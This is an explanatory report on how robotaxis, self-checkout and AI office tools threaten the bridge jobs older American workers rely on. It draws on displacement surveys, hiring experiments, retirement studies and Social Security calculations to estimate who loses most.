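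Remote assistance, in which staff help when a car's software can't determine what to do, would suit people who can't stand all day, but there isn't much of it. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California needed such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. If each case took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 50 full-time staff, though Waymo would need more to keep someone always available.

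### Do daytime and suburban trips protect older drivers?

Older drivers are partly protected from robotaxi competition for now. In Cook and colleagues' Chicago data, drivers over 50 worked more in outlying areas and on weekdays, whereas Waymo began in dense city districts. In a USC Schaeffer Center survey of Los Angeles County, 5 percent of residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with 28 percent who had used a service like Uber or Lyft, and robotaxi users tended to be younger and more educated. Waymo's Los Angeles service area in September was somewhat more than 120 square miles, in a county of about 4,000.

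That shelter is shrinking as Waymo expands. In late October the company announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In August California's regulator approved an expansion that covers 18 counties, although Waymo says it will move gradually. Its cars have also returned to the state's freeways, and the average ride lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles between the second and third quarters.

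If robotaxis leave fewer trips for drivers downtown, some of those drivers will look for work in the suburbs and compete for passengers with the older drivers already there. The older drivers' pay could fall even if no robotaxis operate in their area.

Working in the daytime may become a disadvantage. A company that owns enough robotaxis for a busy evening has spare cars on a quiet morning, and sending one out costs it little. Companies might then use robotaxis for steady demand and human drivers mainly at peak times. Much of the remaining work, and most of the surge pay, would come on Friday and Saturday nights, which older drivers tend to avoid.

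### When might human driving end?

Forecasters expect people to drive most passengers for at least another decade. S&P Global expects self-driving cars to provide about 10 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers around 2041, according to Quartz. It projects that a robotaxi ride will cost over 60 percent less than one with a driver. *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Khosrowshahi thinks robots could provide most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years but probably not in 10, and that Uber expects its total number of drivers and couriers to keep growing for several years. University of Maryland researchers who compared robotaxis with human-driven ride-hailing also concluded that companies like Uber and Lyft remain attractive to passengers and investors for now, according to Maryland Smith (2026).

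Robotaxi fleets are growing faster than Goldman Sachs predicted in 2025. It forecast that the number of robotaxis in the United States would rise from 1,500 that year to about 35,000 in 2030, when they would have 8 percent of the ride-hailing market. Steady growth along that path would give about 2,800 cars in 2026 and 5,300 in 2027. Waymo alone had 4,000 by October 2026, and its target for the end of 2027 is nearly four times that year's figure on this path. It may miss the target, since it has to build and finance the cars. A national date for the end of human driving would also be a poor guide to when it ends in San Francisco or Phoenix.

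A 60-year-old who lives outside the main robotaxi cities could well keep driving until a full pension at 67. A 45-year-old who expects to fall back on driving at 60 would start in 2041, about when S&P Global expects robotaxis to provide half the rides.

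## What does late-career job loss cost, and what does a bridge job save?

Americans who lose a long-held job after 55 are less likely than younger people to find another, and those who don't find one often retire sooner than they planned. A bridge job at half the old pay can make a large difference because it lets a person put off claiming Social Security. For someone due a full benefit of $2,000 a month, waiting from 62 to 67 adds $600 a month for life. If automation removes such jobs, some people who would never have taken one become less secure, and those who need one may face more competition.

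### Getting back to work after 55

The US government surveys households about job loss every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) estimates that between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of the 3.3 million were working again.

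| Age | Working again, January 2024 | Working again, January 2026 | Looking for work, January 2024 | Neither, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 74.5% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 55–64 | 55.3% | 57.3% | 16.1% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 34.4% | 38.6% | 13.1% | 52.5% |

*People who had lost a job of at least three years' standing in the three calendar years before each survey.*

The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 1. Long-tenured displaced workers by age, sex, race*. The Bureau considers the differences between the two rounds too small to mean much. The gap between age groups is far larger, but some of it reflects choice, since a 66-year-old with a pension may be glad to stop working. Among men aged 55 to 64, the share who had stopped looking for work fell from 36.6 percent in 2024 to 19.6 percent in 2026, so a larger share had either found jobs or kept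 looking.

The survey shows who has work on one date, but not how long they took to find it. In data from 1996 to 2007, displaced men aged 50 to 61 were 39 percent less likely to find a job in any given month than men aged 25 to 34, according to *Age Differences in Job Displacement, Job Search, and Reemployment*. The same age gap among women was 18 percent. If a younger man has a 20 percent chance of finding work each month, the older man's chance is about 12 percent. At those rates, 74 percent of the younger men and 54 percent of the older men would have found a job after six months.

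Older workers in the same data lost their jobs less often, but only because they had usually been with their employer longer. Someone who starts a bridge job at 59 loses the protection of long tenure.

Chan and Stevens (2001), in *Job Loss and Employment Behavior of Older Workers*, used the Health and Retirement Study to estimate how quickly people returned to work in the ten years after a job loss, and how quickly they left the new job. Four years after losing a job at 55, people were still 20 percentage points less likely to be working than similar workers who had kept their jobs.

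This is partly because the new jobs often didn't last. In the economists' first estimates, which covered only men, 74 percent of those who lost a job at 55 had returned to work within two years, but only 61 percent were working at the two-year mark, compared with 91 percent of men who had not lost a job. Men who started a new job at 55 after a layoff had a 42 percent chance of leaving work within three years, twice the chance for other men. Of those who lost a job at 62, fewer than a third returned within two years. Plant closures and individual layoffs had similar effects, which makes it less likely that the results are explained by employers letting their weakest staff go.

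### What the new job pays

Of the people who had lost full-time jobs and were working again in January 2026, 82 percent had another full-time job, 10 percent worked part-time and 8 percent were self-employed or worked unpaid in a family business, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*. About 49 percent of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Just over a quarter earned at least a fifth less, as did about 35 percent of those who had worked in wholesale or retail trade.

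These figures cover all ages and leave out everyone who is still without a job, so they understate what a typical displaced worker loses. Farber (2017), in *Employment, Hours, and Earnings Consequences of Job Loss*, examined the same surveys from 1984 to 2016. People who moved from one full-time job to another lost relatively little weekly pay on average, and a substantial minority earned more. Most of the cost came from the difficulty of finding full-time work.

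Good pay figures for older workers alone are scarce. The NZ Herald's *Older workers make up a bigger share of the long-term unemployed* cites economist Heidi Shierholz's estimate that people aged 54 to 65 who lost a job earned 13.5 percent less in their next one. Some of that drop may come from shorter hours, which some older workers prefer. Losses also vary widely around the average. A bookkeeper who finds another bookkeeping job may lose nothing, while one who moves to a part-time till job could easily lose half.

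### How employers respond to older applicants

Survey data can't show whether older people take longer to find work because employers turn them down or because they search less and hold out for better pay. For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019), Neumark, Burn and Button sent more than 40,000 fictitious applications for over 13,000 advertised jobs in 12 American cities and counted how many employers called back. Each application gave a high school graduation year that implied an age of about 30, 50 or 65. The fictitious women applied for administrative and retail sales jobs, and the men for retail sales, security and cleaning jobs, so most of the openings were for low-barrier work.

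Women applying for administrative jobs got a callback for 14.4 percent of applications at age 30, 10.3 percent at 50 and 7.6 percent at 65. At those rates, a 30-year-old would need to send about seven applications per callback on average, and a 65-year-old about thirteen. In retail sales, the callback rate fell from 28.7 percent in the youngest group to 18.4 percent in the oldest for women, and from 20.9 to 14.7 percent for men. The age gaps for men in security and cleaning jobs were smaller and less consistent.

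Critics pointed out that researchers in earlier experiments of this kind gave old and young applicants the same few years of experience to make them comparable. A 65-year-old with ten years of work on her résumé looks as if she went decades without working, which could put employers off for reasons other than age. Neumark, Burn and Button therefore gave some of the older applicants a full career history. On some résumés they also included a move to a less demanding job late in life, as a real bridge-job seeker's would show.

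The callback gap may also mismeasure discrimination because people's abilities tend to diverge as they age, so two 65-year-olds with identical résumés may differ more than two such 30-year-olds. If an employer is looking for someone outstanding, this wider spread makes an older applicant more attractive, and the gap will understate discrimination. If the employer only wants to avoid a bad hire, the spread makes her less attractive, and the gap will overstate it. The economists used differences in résumé quality to correct for this. After the correction, the evidence of discrimination against older women held up, but the evidence for men was considerably weaker.

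Some employers may reject older applicants because they expect a 65-year-old to retire soon or struggle with heavy boxes, not because they dislike older people. American law, which protects workers aged 40 and over, generally forbids judging an individual by such averages, and the applicant misses the interview whatever the employer's motive. A callback is only the first step towards a job, and many people find low-barrier work through a friend or by walking into a shop. The experiment therefore measures only how employers respond to applications from strangers, and most people trying to enter a new field at 60 are strangers to the employers there.

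In January 2024, 66.5 percent of displaced women aged 55 to 64 had found work, compared with 46.0 percent of men. This does not contradict the experiment's result for women, because the experiment compares older women with younger women who apply for the same job. Displaced men and women differ in the jobs they lost, the pensions they hold and the pay they will accept. Older women may find work sooner because they apply for more jobs or settle for less.

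### Job loss and unplanned retirement

People who lose a job late in life and don't find another usually stop working earlier than they had intended. *Retiring Earlier Than Planned* (Munnell, Rutledge and Sanzenbacher, 2019) followed 3,941 people in the Health and Retirement Study who were working at about 58 and had given the age they planned to stop. Thirty-seven percent retired fully at least a year before that age, as did more than half of those who had planned to work to 66 or later.

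Economists compared people who had a health, job, family or financial shock with similar people who did not. Losing a job without finding another raised the chance of retiring early by 27.6 percentage points. Those who lost a job and found a new one were 6.6 points less likely to retire early than people who had not lost a job. Changing jobs voluntarily lowered the chance by 6.8 points.

The 34-point gap in early retirement between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of a bridge job alone, because people who find a new job at 60 are probably healthier and keener to work than those who don't. People who decide to retire on the day of the layoff also count as having failed to find a job, so in some cases retirement is the reason they have no new job. Still, about two-thirds of those who lost a job never found another before their planned retirement age, which is discouraging for anyone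 counting on a bridge job.

Only 8.3 percent of the sample lost a job and did not find another. Without these losses, the share retiring early would have been 2.3 percentage points lower (27.6 percent of 8.3). If everyone had been in perfect health, it would have been 4.8 points lower. All the shocks together explained only about a quarter of early retirements, and the economists suspect that many of the rest come from hard-to-measure factors, such as the appeal of free time.

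AI may be adding to early exits from office work. Sanzenbacher's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* reports how the increase in older workers leaving exposed jobs since ChatGPT's launch varies by occupation. The predicted rise in the share who stopped working was close to zero for painters, between 9 and 16 percent for jobs in the middle of the exposure range, and over 25 percent for computer programmers. These rises are relative to each group's earlier rate, so a 16 percent rise would take a rate of 10 in 100 a year to between 11 and 12. The data don't distinguish people whose employers pushed them out from those who preferred to retire rather than learn new tools.

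### A worked case: losing a job at 59

Suppose a woman loses a $48,000-a-year job at 59 after 35 years of work. Her full Social Security benefit would be about $2,000 a month, starting at 67. She can take a job at half her old pay until then, or she can stop working, live on savings for three years and claim 70 percent of the full benefit, $1,400 a month, at 62. All amounts are before tax and in today's money, and Social Security payments rise with prices.

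If she had kept her career job until 67, she would have earned $384,000. The half-pay bridge job pays her $192,000 over the eight years. If she stops working instead, she earns nothing and collects $84,000 in benefits between 62 and 67, which is $108,000 less than the bridge job would have paid. She then receives $600 a month less for the rest of her life. If she lives to 85, that adds $129,600, for a total difference of nearly $238,000.

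| Age when she stops work and claims | Share of full benefit | Monthly benefit | Half-pay earnings since 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 70% | $1,400 | $72,000 |
| 63 | 75% | $1,500 | $96,000 |
| 64 | 80% | $1,600 | $120,000 |
| 65 | 86.7% | $1,733 | $144,000 |
| 66 | 93.3% | $1,867 | $168,000 |
| 67 | 100% | $2,000 | $192,000 |

Each extra year in the bridge job brings her $24,000 in wages and raises her monthly benefit by $100 at first and by about $133 after 64. Almost all of the increase comes from waiting to claim. Social Security bases the full benefit on a person's 35 highest-earning years, and a year at half pay doesn't replace any of hers. For someone with only 30 years of earnings, each of the first five bridge years would replace a year with no earnings and add about $18 a month. That is because $24,000 spread over 420 months is $57, and the formula pays 32 cents on the dollar at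 this income level.

Claiming early is sometimes the better choice. Someone who could claim at 62 but waits until 67 gives up $84,000 in benefits, and the extra $600 a month takes 140 months to make up for it, until the person is nearly 79. A 62-year-old in poor health may sensibly claim at once. The woman in the example could also claim at 62 and keep the half-pay job, since $24,000 is just under the 2026 earnings limit for people who claim early. She would then have $40,800 a year until 67, but her benefit would stay at the lower rate.

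Now suppose automation ends her bridge job at 64 and she can't find another. She claims $1,600 a month. By 67 she has missed $72,000 in wages and collected $57,600 in benefits, a net loss of $14,400. Her benefit is also $400 a month lower for life, which costs her another $86,400 by age 85. Most of the harm therefore comes after 67, when she would not have been working anyway, and a study that followed her pay for three years would miss it.

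Sanzenbacher notes that Social Security's trust fund will run out in 2032 and that benefits will then fall by 22 percent unless Congress acts. That would cut the $1,400 benefit to $1,092 and the full benefit to $1,560. The example also leaves out health insurance, which she would need to buy or get from an employer until Medicare covers her at 65.

### Why a fallback matters to people who never use it

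A person can value the option of driving or shop work the way a homeowner values fire insurance. On average, the option is worth the chance of needing it times how much more it would pay than the next best choice.

A hypothetical 57-year-old clerk has a 20 percent chance of losing his job and needing a stopgap for three years. Driving would pay him $24,000 a year after expenses, and his next best option, a part-time shop job, would pay $15,000. If driving jobs disappear, his expected loss is 20 percent of the $27,000 difference over three years, or $5,400, even though he would probably never have driven.

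The loss grows quickly when automation removes several options. If the shop job disappeared and driving remained, the clerk would lose nothing, because he would have chosen driving anyway. If both disappeared and nothing replaced them, he would lose 20 percent of $72,000, or $14,400. Forecasts that study one occupation at a time make the mistake of adding up the effect of each technology separately, which here gives $5,400, a little over a third of the true loss.

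Any single fallback is probably worth much less than in the example, because people differ in what they would do after a layoff. In the tax records, only a small fraction of displaced workers took up driving even after Uber arrived. As a rough check, access to Uber driving reduced laid-off workers' average debt by $689, which is worth about $140 to a worker with a 20 percent chance of a layoff. That figure understates the benefit because it leaves out money that drivers earned and spent, but it is far below the $5,400 in the example.

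A dollar average also leaves out timing. A fallback job pays when other income has stopped, and $500 matters more when someone is behind on the rent than in a normal month. Without that fallback, a 55-year-old might save more, turn down a better job at a shaky start-up or put up with a bad manager.

A fallback job can also affect a worker's pay in her current job. In a common economic model, her pay equals the wage she could earn elsewhere plus a share of the difference between that wage and what she is worth to her employer. Suppose she is worth $30 an hour to her employer, could earn $18 elsewhere and gets half of the difference. She earns $24. If the wage she could earn elsewhere drops to $12, her pay falls to $21, even though she does the same work for the same employer.

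Evidence for this effect is mixed. *Does Industrial Composition Matter for Wages?* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2012) found that when American cities lost high-paying industries, pay also fell in the industries that remained, as the model predicts. But *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) studied four Austrian reforms to unemployment benefits and found that an extra dollar of benefit raised workers' pay by less than a cent.

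The two results are compatible if employers respond to the jobs their staff could move to but not to the benefits they could draw. Low-barrier jobs would then affect pay, but perhaps less for older staff, who move between jobs and places less often, according to Pizzinelli and Tavares in *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*. An employer who knows that a 59-year-old is unlikely to leave has little reason to pay her more to stay, whether or not robotaxis replace driving jobs. For this age group, the argument that a fallback job provides insurance is therefore stronger than the argument that it raises pay.

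### When displaced office workers compete for the same jobs

Automation in one occupation can harm workers in another, because the people it displaces compete for the same jobs. Economists call this crowding. Imagine a town where shops and security firms fill 100 vacancies a month from 150 applicants, so two in three succeed. Then 50 former clerks start applying. If employers treat everyone alike, half of the 200 applicants get a job. If employers prefer the clerks and hire 40 of them, the original 150 applicants compete for the other 60 jobs and only 40 percent succeed. Former clerks aged 60 may also lose out, because employers may favor younger clerks.

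Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that something like this happened in the United States after 2000. Demand for the thinking work that graduates do had risen for decades, but then it fell while the number of graduates kept growing. Graduates moved into jobs that less-educated people had held, and those people moved into lower-level jobs or stopped working. Autor and Dorn found that older graduates drifted into low-paid jobs between 1980 and 2005, which fits the first of these moves.

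Other evidence suggests that low-skilled jobs are less crowded than the theory implies. Abel and Deitz (2016) found in *Underemployment in the Early Careers of College Graduates Following the Great Recession* that relatively few recent graduates were in low-skilled service jobs. Many of those without graduate-level work had fairly well-paid jobs that needed some knowledge. The young women who found other work after the switch to dial telephones also don't seem to have crowded anyone out. But older workers might end up in worse jobs than the graduates did, because a former office manager of 58 has less time than a graduate of 24 to wait for a fairly well-paid job.

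The outcome depends on whether the number of low-barrier jobs can grow. Restaurants and care agencies can hire more people if wages fall or customers spend more. When more drivers join ride-hailing apps, they wait longer between trips. But if AI is also reducing the need for cashiers, guards and call-centre staff, more applicants will compete for fewer vacancies. Neither the telephone study nor the research on graduates covers that combination.

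In the January 2026 survey, 76.8 percent of people displaced from the information industry, which includes software and publishing, had found new work, up from two years earlier. Among those displaced from hotels, restaurants and leisure, the share had fallen to 55.3 percent. This is a weak, early hint of crowding, with former office workers taking jobs that hospitality workers used to move into. A slump in hospitality hiring would produce the same pattern, and the survey doesn't record which jobs the two groups applied for.

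## Which groups lose most?

Young people have lost the most openings since employers began using AI for office work. An older person who loses a job usually loses more than a younger person does and has fewer ways to replace it. Secretaries and office clerks, most of them women, are among the office workers least able to cope with a layoff. Robotaxis mainly threaten the jobs of men, many of them immigrants. Researchers have measured only some of these differences and have inferred the rest from who holds which jobs.

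Which group loses most depends on how many of its members lose work, how much each of them loses, how long the loss lasts and what other jobs they can get. Suppose AI keeps 100 graduates out of the jobs they trained for, and each earns $6,000 a year less elsewhere for three years. Together they lose $1.8 million. Suppose it also replaces ten 60-year-old clerks who each earn $48,000 a year. If none of the clerks works again before 67, they lose $3.36 million between them. If each finds a bridge job at half the old pay, they lose $1.68 million, slightly less than the graduates.

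### Fewer openings for young office workers

The newest evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the company's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. Employers hired fewer newcomers into exposed jobs, while young people already in them left no more often than before.

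Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, so the shortfall doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers are unemployed. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of a clerk job widens the gap twice, by lowering the count of exposed jobs and raising the count of other jobs.

AI may not explain the whole gap either. The most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than the least exposed fifth for this age group. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points and left only weak evidence that it was more than chance. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may hurt them because it can do much of what graduates learn. More and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

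The main evidence that AI had an effect is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and it doesn't appear where they mostly use AI for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to weak hiring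 rather than layoffs, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

The size of the gap depends on which years are used to project growth. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, extends the 2015 to 2019 growth rate instead and finds a gap of about 3 million, or 8 percent. The longer period gives a smaller gap because it includes the 2008 recession, which lowers expected growth.

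These estimates can't show how many of the missing workers are young, because nobody can observe who would have filled a job that never opened. Job advertisements offer some indirect evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But entry-level applicants can be any age. A 59-year-old former shop manager looking for her first office job answers the same advertisements as a 22-year-old.

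### Why steady employment can hide weaker hiring of older people

The payroll data show no comparable shortfall for workers aged 50 and over. Their employment grew about 1 point less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error of about 6 points. In occupations where people mostly use AI for help, employment of workers over 40 grew faster than in other occupations.

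These figures count everyone in a job, so they mostly describe people who already had one. In an industry with 1,000 older clerks, 100 might leave each year while employers hire 100 others over 50. If both numbers drop to 75, there are still 1,000 older clerks, but employers hire a quarter fewer older applicants. Something like this may be happening, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 in every age group, in both exposed and less exposed jobs. Older workers are therefore less likely to leave their jobs, and older people looking for work have fewer openings to apply for.

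The payroll sample also leaves out many bridge jobs. It covers only full-time employees, whereas many bridge jobs are part-time. It underrepresents shops, restaurants and small firms, and it excludes contract drivers, so the reassuring result for the over-50s applies much better to career jobs than to bridge jobs.

### Older workers who leave exposed jobs

Office workers have usually stayed in work longer than people in physical jobs. The Center for Retirement Research tested whether that advantage has shrunk since ChatGPT's launch, using the US government's monthly household survey from 2014 to 2026. Participants answer the survey for four consecutive months, then for four more after an eight-month break. The Center looked at people aged 55 and over who had a job in their fourth month and checked whether they were still working in their last, a year later. It excluded people whose year ended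 during the worst of the pandemic or straddled ChatGPT's launch.

Programmers already had longer careers than painters before the launch, so comparing the two groups only afterwards would have been misleading. The study therefore estimated the relationship between exposure and the chance of stopping work before the launch, and how much it changed afterwards. It adjusted for differences in pay, education, family and other characteristics.

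Before the launch, workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (18 points on Digital Planet's scale of 0 to 100) were 0.55 percentage points less likely to stop working within a year. Afterwards, their chance of stopping rose by 0.50 percentage points relative to others, which nearly eliminated that difference. For every 1,000 older workers, that is five more people who stop working each year.

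About 0.28 points of the rise came from jobless people who were looking for work. The number who had stopped looking rose by a similar amount, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The share who called themselves retired hardly changed. People who retire by choice don't usually look for work, so employers probably pushed out at least some of those who left.

The rise of over 25 percent for computer programmers is a prediction from these results, not a direct count. The predicted share who stop working within a year goes from 8.7 to 11.1 percent among programmers, from 9.9 to 12.1 percent among accountants, and from 13.5 to 13.7 percent among painters, a relative rise of about 2 percent. Programmers would still be less likely to stop than painters. The model applies one overall relationship between exposure and leaving work to the typical person in each job, so it would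 miss an effect specific to programming.

Other events may have affected office workers after November 2022. The Center notes that federal research cuts could have made AI's effect look larger than it is. A boom in AI start-ups could have made it look smaller by creating temporary demand for exposed workers. Higher interest rates and the end of remote work at some companies could also have led older office staff to leave. The study doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of AI.

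The payroll results for the over-50s are consistent with the household survey. The most and least exposed fifths of workers are at least 40 points apart on Digital Planet's scale, or more than two standard deviations. At half a percentage point per standard deviation, that is roughly one extra exit a year per 100 workers, or about four over three and a half years, which is within the payroll study's margin of error. Payroll records also don't distinguish between people who leave an employer to retire, become unemployed or move to another firm.

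The household study almost certainly leaves out people whose main work is driving for Uber or Lyft. Its chart of exposure by age excludes the self-employed, and its estimates adjust for weekly earnings, which the survey reports only for people who are not self-employed, according to a note to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series on drivers' work from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Someone who works in an office and drives at weekends would count as an office worker.

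### How much each person loses, and for how long

Among new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment has fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, according to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper. On a starting salary of $46,000, that drop in earnings is about $6,000 a year. Part of it comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries.

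Older workers usually lose more than younger ones when they lose a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study by Couch and Placzek that found older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers. It also cites a study by Gathmann and co-authors, which found that workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job four years after a mass layoff, while those under 50 had lost almost nothing.

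Young workers who lose their jobs have more time to recover, but a lasting pay cut also adds up over more years. Kletzer and Fairlie found that young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3 percent less at first and 9.1 percent less five years later. If a worker who expected $46,000 a year stayed 9.1 percent behind for 40 years, the loss would come to about $167,000. A 60-year-old clerk who moved from a $48,000 job to a bridge job at half the pay and worked until 67 would lose $168,000. Bartal and co-authors found that the youngest and oldest workers lose most from job loss and those in between lose least.

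The clerk who finds no bridge job loses twice as much in wages, and claiming Social Security early would also lower her income after 67. Older people's total loss depends mainly on whether they work again, and young people's on how quickly they catch up.

### Which office workers could cope with a layoff

Two occupations can be equally exposed to AI while their workers differ greatly in how well they could manage without their jobs. Manning and Aguirre, who work at the research organisation GovAI, call this ability adaptive capacity. They score 356 occupations, which cover 96 percent of American workers, on four characteristics:

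- The typical worker's savings, minus unsecured debts. Homes, businesses and cars don't count because people can't quickly spend them.
- How closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- How many jobs there are per square mile in the places where its workers live.
- The share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

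The economists calculate how far each occupation is from the average on each of the four characteristics, weight them equally and rank the results. Secretaries score 14 out of 100, so the typical secretary is better placed than only 14 percent of American workers. Marketing managers, who are just as exposed to AI, score 100.

Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for that capacity. More than two-thirds of this group are general office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries (1.7 million). The rest include medical secretaries, insurance agents and payroll clerks. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity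 to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

An occupation's score can hide large differences between its workers. Manning and colleagues contrast a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the same high score. The age component can also mislead, since an occupation may have many older workers because its employers are willing to hire them.

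Clerical jobs stayed near the bottom of the index when the economists calculated it in other ways, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on their choice of weights. A more serious problem for bridge jobs is that the index relies on studies of local layoffs, in which other occupations stayed stable. Manning and colleagues warn that when AI affects a cluster of related occupations at once, the number of jobs left may matter more than a worker's own characteristics. A secretary's skills transfer easily to a receptionist's job, but that helps little if offices are also hiring fewer receptionists.

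### Do older workers gain from AI on average?

Pizzinelli and Tavares find that older workers are more often in jobs that AI helps, both among people with a college education and among those without. They identified these jobs by features that make employers and customers want a person in charge, such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for errors, serious consequences if something goes wrong and frequent independent decisions. For example, the work of legal assistants and judges is similarly exposed to AI, but few people would accept an unsupervised AI as a judge.

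A job's score also rises with the years of training it requires, so low-barrier jobs tend to score worse. Older people hold more of the higher-scoring jobs largely because they have had decades to move up to them. Someone who leaves a senior post at 58 and looks for clerical work goes from a job that AI is likely to help with to one that it is more likely to replace.

Older workers who stay in career jobs also need to learn the new tools. The Center for Retirement Research cites a survey in which 18 percent of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, a much lower share than of workers in their 30s and 40s.

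Earlier waves of automation were hardest on men who were well into their careers. Pizzinelli and Tavares followed groups of American men by year of birth as factory jobs declined between 1980 and 2000. Among those born from 1935 to 1944, who were about 36 to 45 in 1980, the share working in manufacturing fell by more than 7 percentage points, while the share in lower-paying industries rose by about 9 points. For men born about a decade later, the manufacturing share fell by 3 points, and a third of that shift went to better-paying industries. Men born from 1955 to 1964 moved mainly from low-paying industries to high-paying ones.

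Some of the younger men's progress would have happened anyway, since people usually move to better-paid work early in their careers. Even so, the oldest group entered their last working years with worse jobs, and most had little time to recover. People now aged about 45 could be in a similar position if AI reduces demand for their work over the next decade.

### What other jobs remain

Many of the jobs likely to decline are low-paid ones that people might otherwise fall back on. McKinsey researchers estimate that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect more than 70 percent of the declining employment to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Only about one in seven of the workers who need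 to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of growing jobs require credentials.

These projections cover workers of all ages and depend on how fast employers adopt automation. But if they are right, older people face a particular problem, because they often choose driving, shop or clerical work that they can start without a credential. Many jobs in construction and healthcare, where McKinsey expects much of the growth, are physically hard or require a licence.

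When the same jobs disappear, young people may lose a path to higher pay. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck described secretarial, bookkeeping and customer-service jobs as gateways that people use to move from low-paid to better-paid work. Half of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure are gateways, and government projections show demand falling for all of them. A 24-year-old who can't become a bookkeeper may miss out on years of higher pay later, while a 60-year-old who can't become one loses the job's wage and is more likely to have no other offer.

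### Driving, clerical and shop work compared

Much of the evidence on who loses combines forecasts for an occupation with a description of the people in it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this method, and Manning and Aguirre also use it. The method shows which groups are exposed to a technology but not what has happened to them. In the table, "measured" means researchers observed a change in jobs, trips or departures, and "inferred" means the answer follows from who does the work or how employers treat them.

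| Likely to lose most, by | Driving | Clerical work | Shop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older drivers, who have fewer other jobs open to them (inferred) | Young applicants lose openings, and older staff stop working more often (measured for exposed jobs as a whole) | Young people by number, older people by lack of alternatives (inferred) |
| Sex | Men, since only 22% of Lyft drivers are women (inferred) | Women, who hold 86% of the exposed jobs with the least adaptive capacity (inferred) | Older women, whose callbacks from employers fall most with age (inferred) |
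| Education | People without college, whose options narrow earlier (inferred) | No clear difference among the young, who also lose openings in jobs that need no degree (measured for exposed jobs as a whole) | People without college (inferred) |
| Race | People of color, who are 76% of Lyft drivers (inferred) | White workers by number, since they hold 83% of the more exposed jobs among over-55s (inferred) | Unknown |
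| Birthplace | Immigrants, who were 42% of new drivers in 2016 (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Place | Cities with robotaxis, where trips per hour fell twice as much as nationally (measured) | College towns and state capitals (inferred) | Unknown |

Researchers know least about shop work, although about a million cashiers and shop assistants were 55 or over in 2024. Twice as many were under 25, according to government figures compiled by DesignRush (2025), an online business directory. Many of the younger workers would leave within a few years even without self-checkout, while older cashiers may be relying on the job until their pensions start.

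Older workers in jobs that are highly exposed to AI are better off than those in less exposed jobs. Half of them have a bachelor's degree, compared with 27 percent of the less exposed group, and they earn an average of $1,410 a week, compared with $869, according to the Center for Retirement Research. Black and Hispanic people make up 11 percent of the highly exposed group and more than 21 percent of the less exposed group. A forecast based only on chatbots would therefore place most of the harm on white graduates and count jobs threatened by robotaxis and self-checkout as safe.

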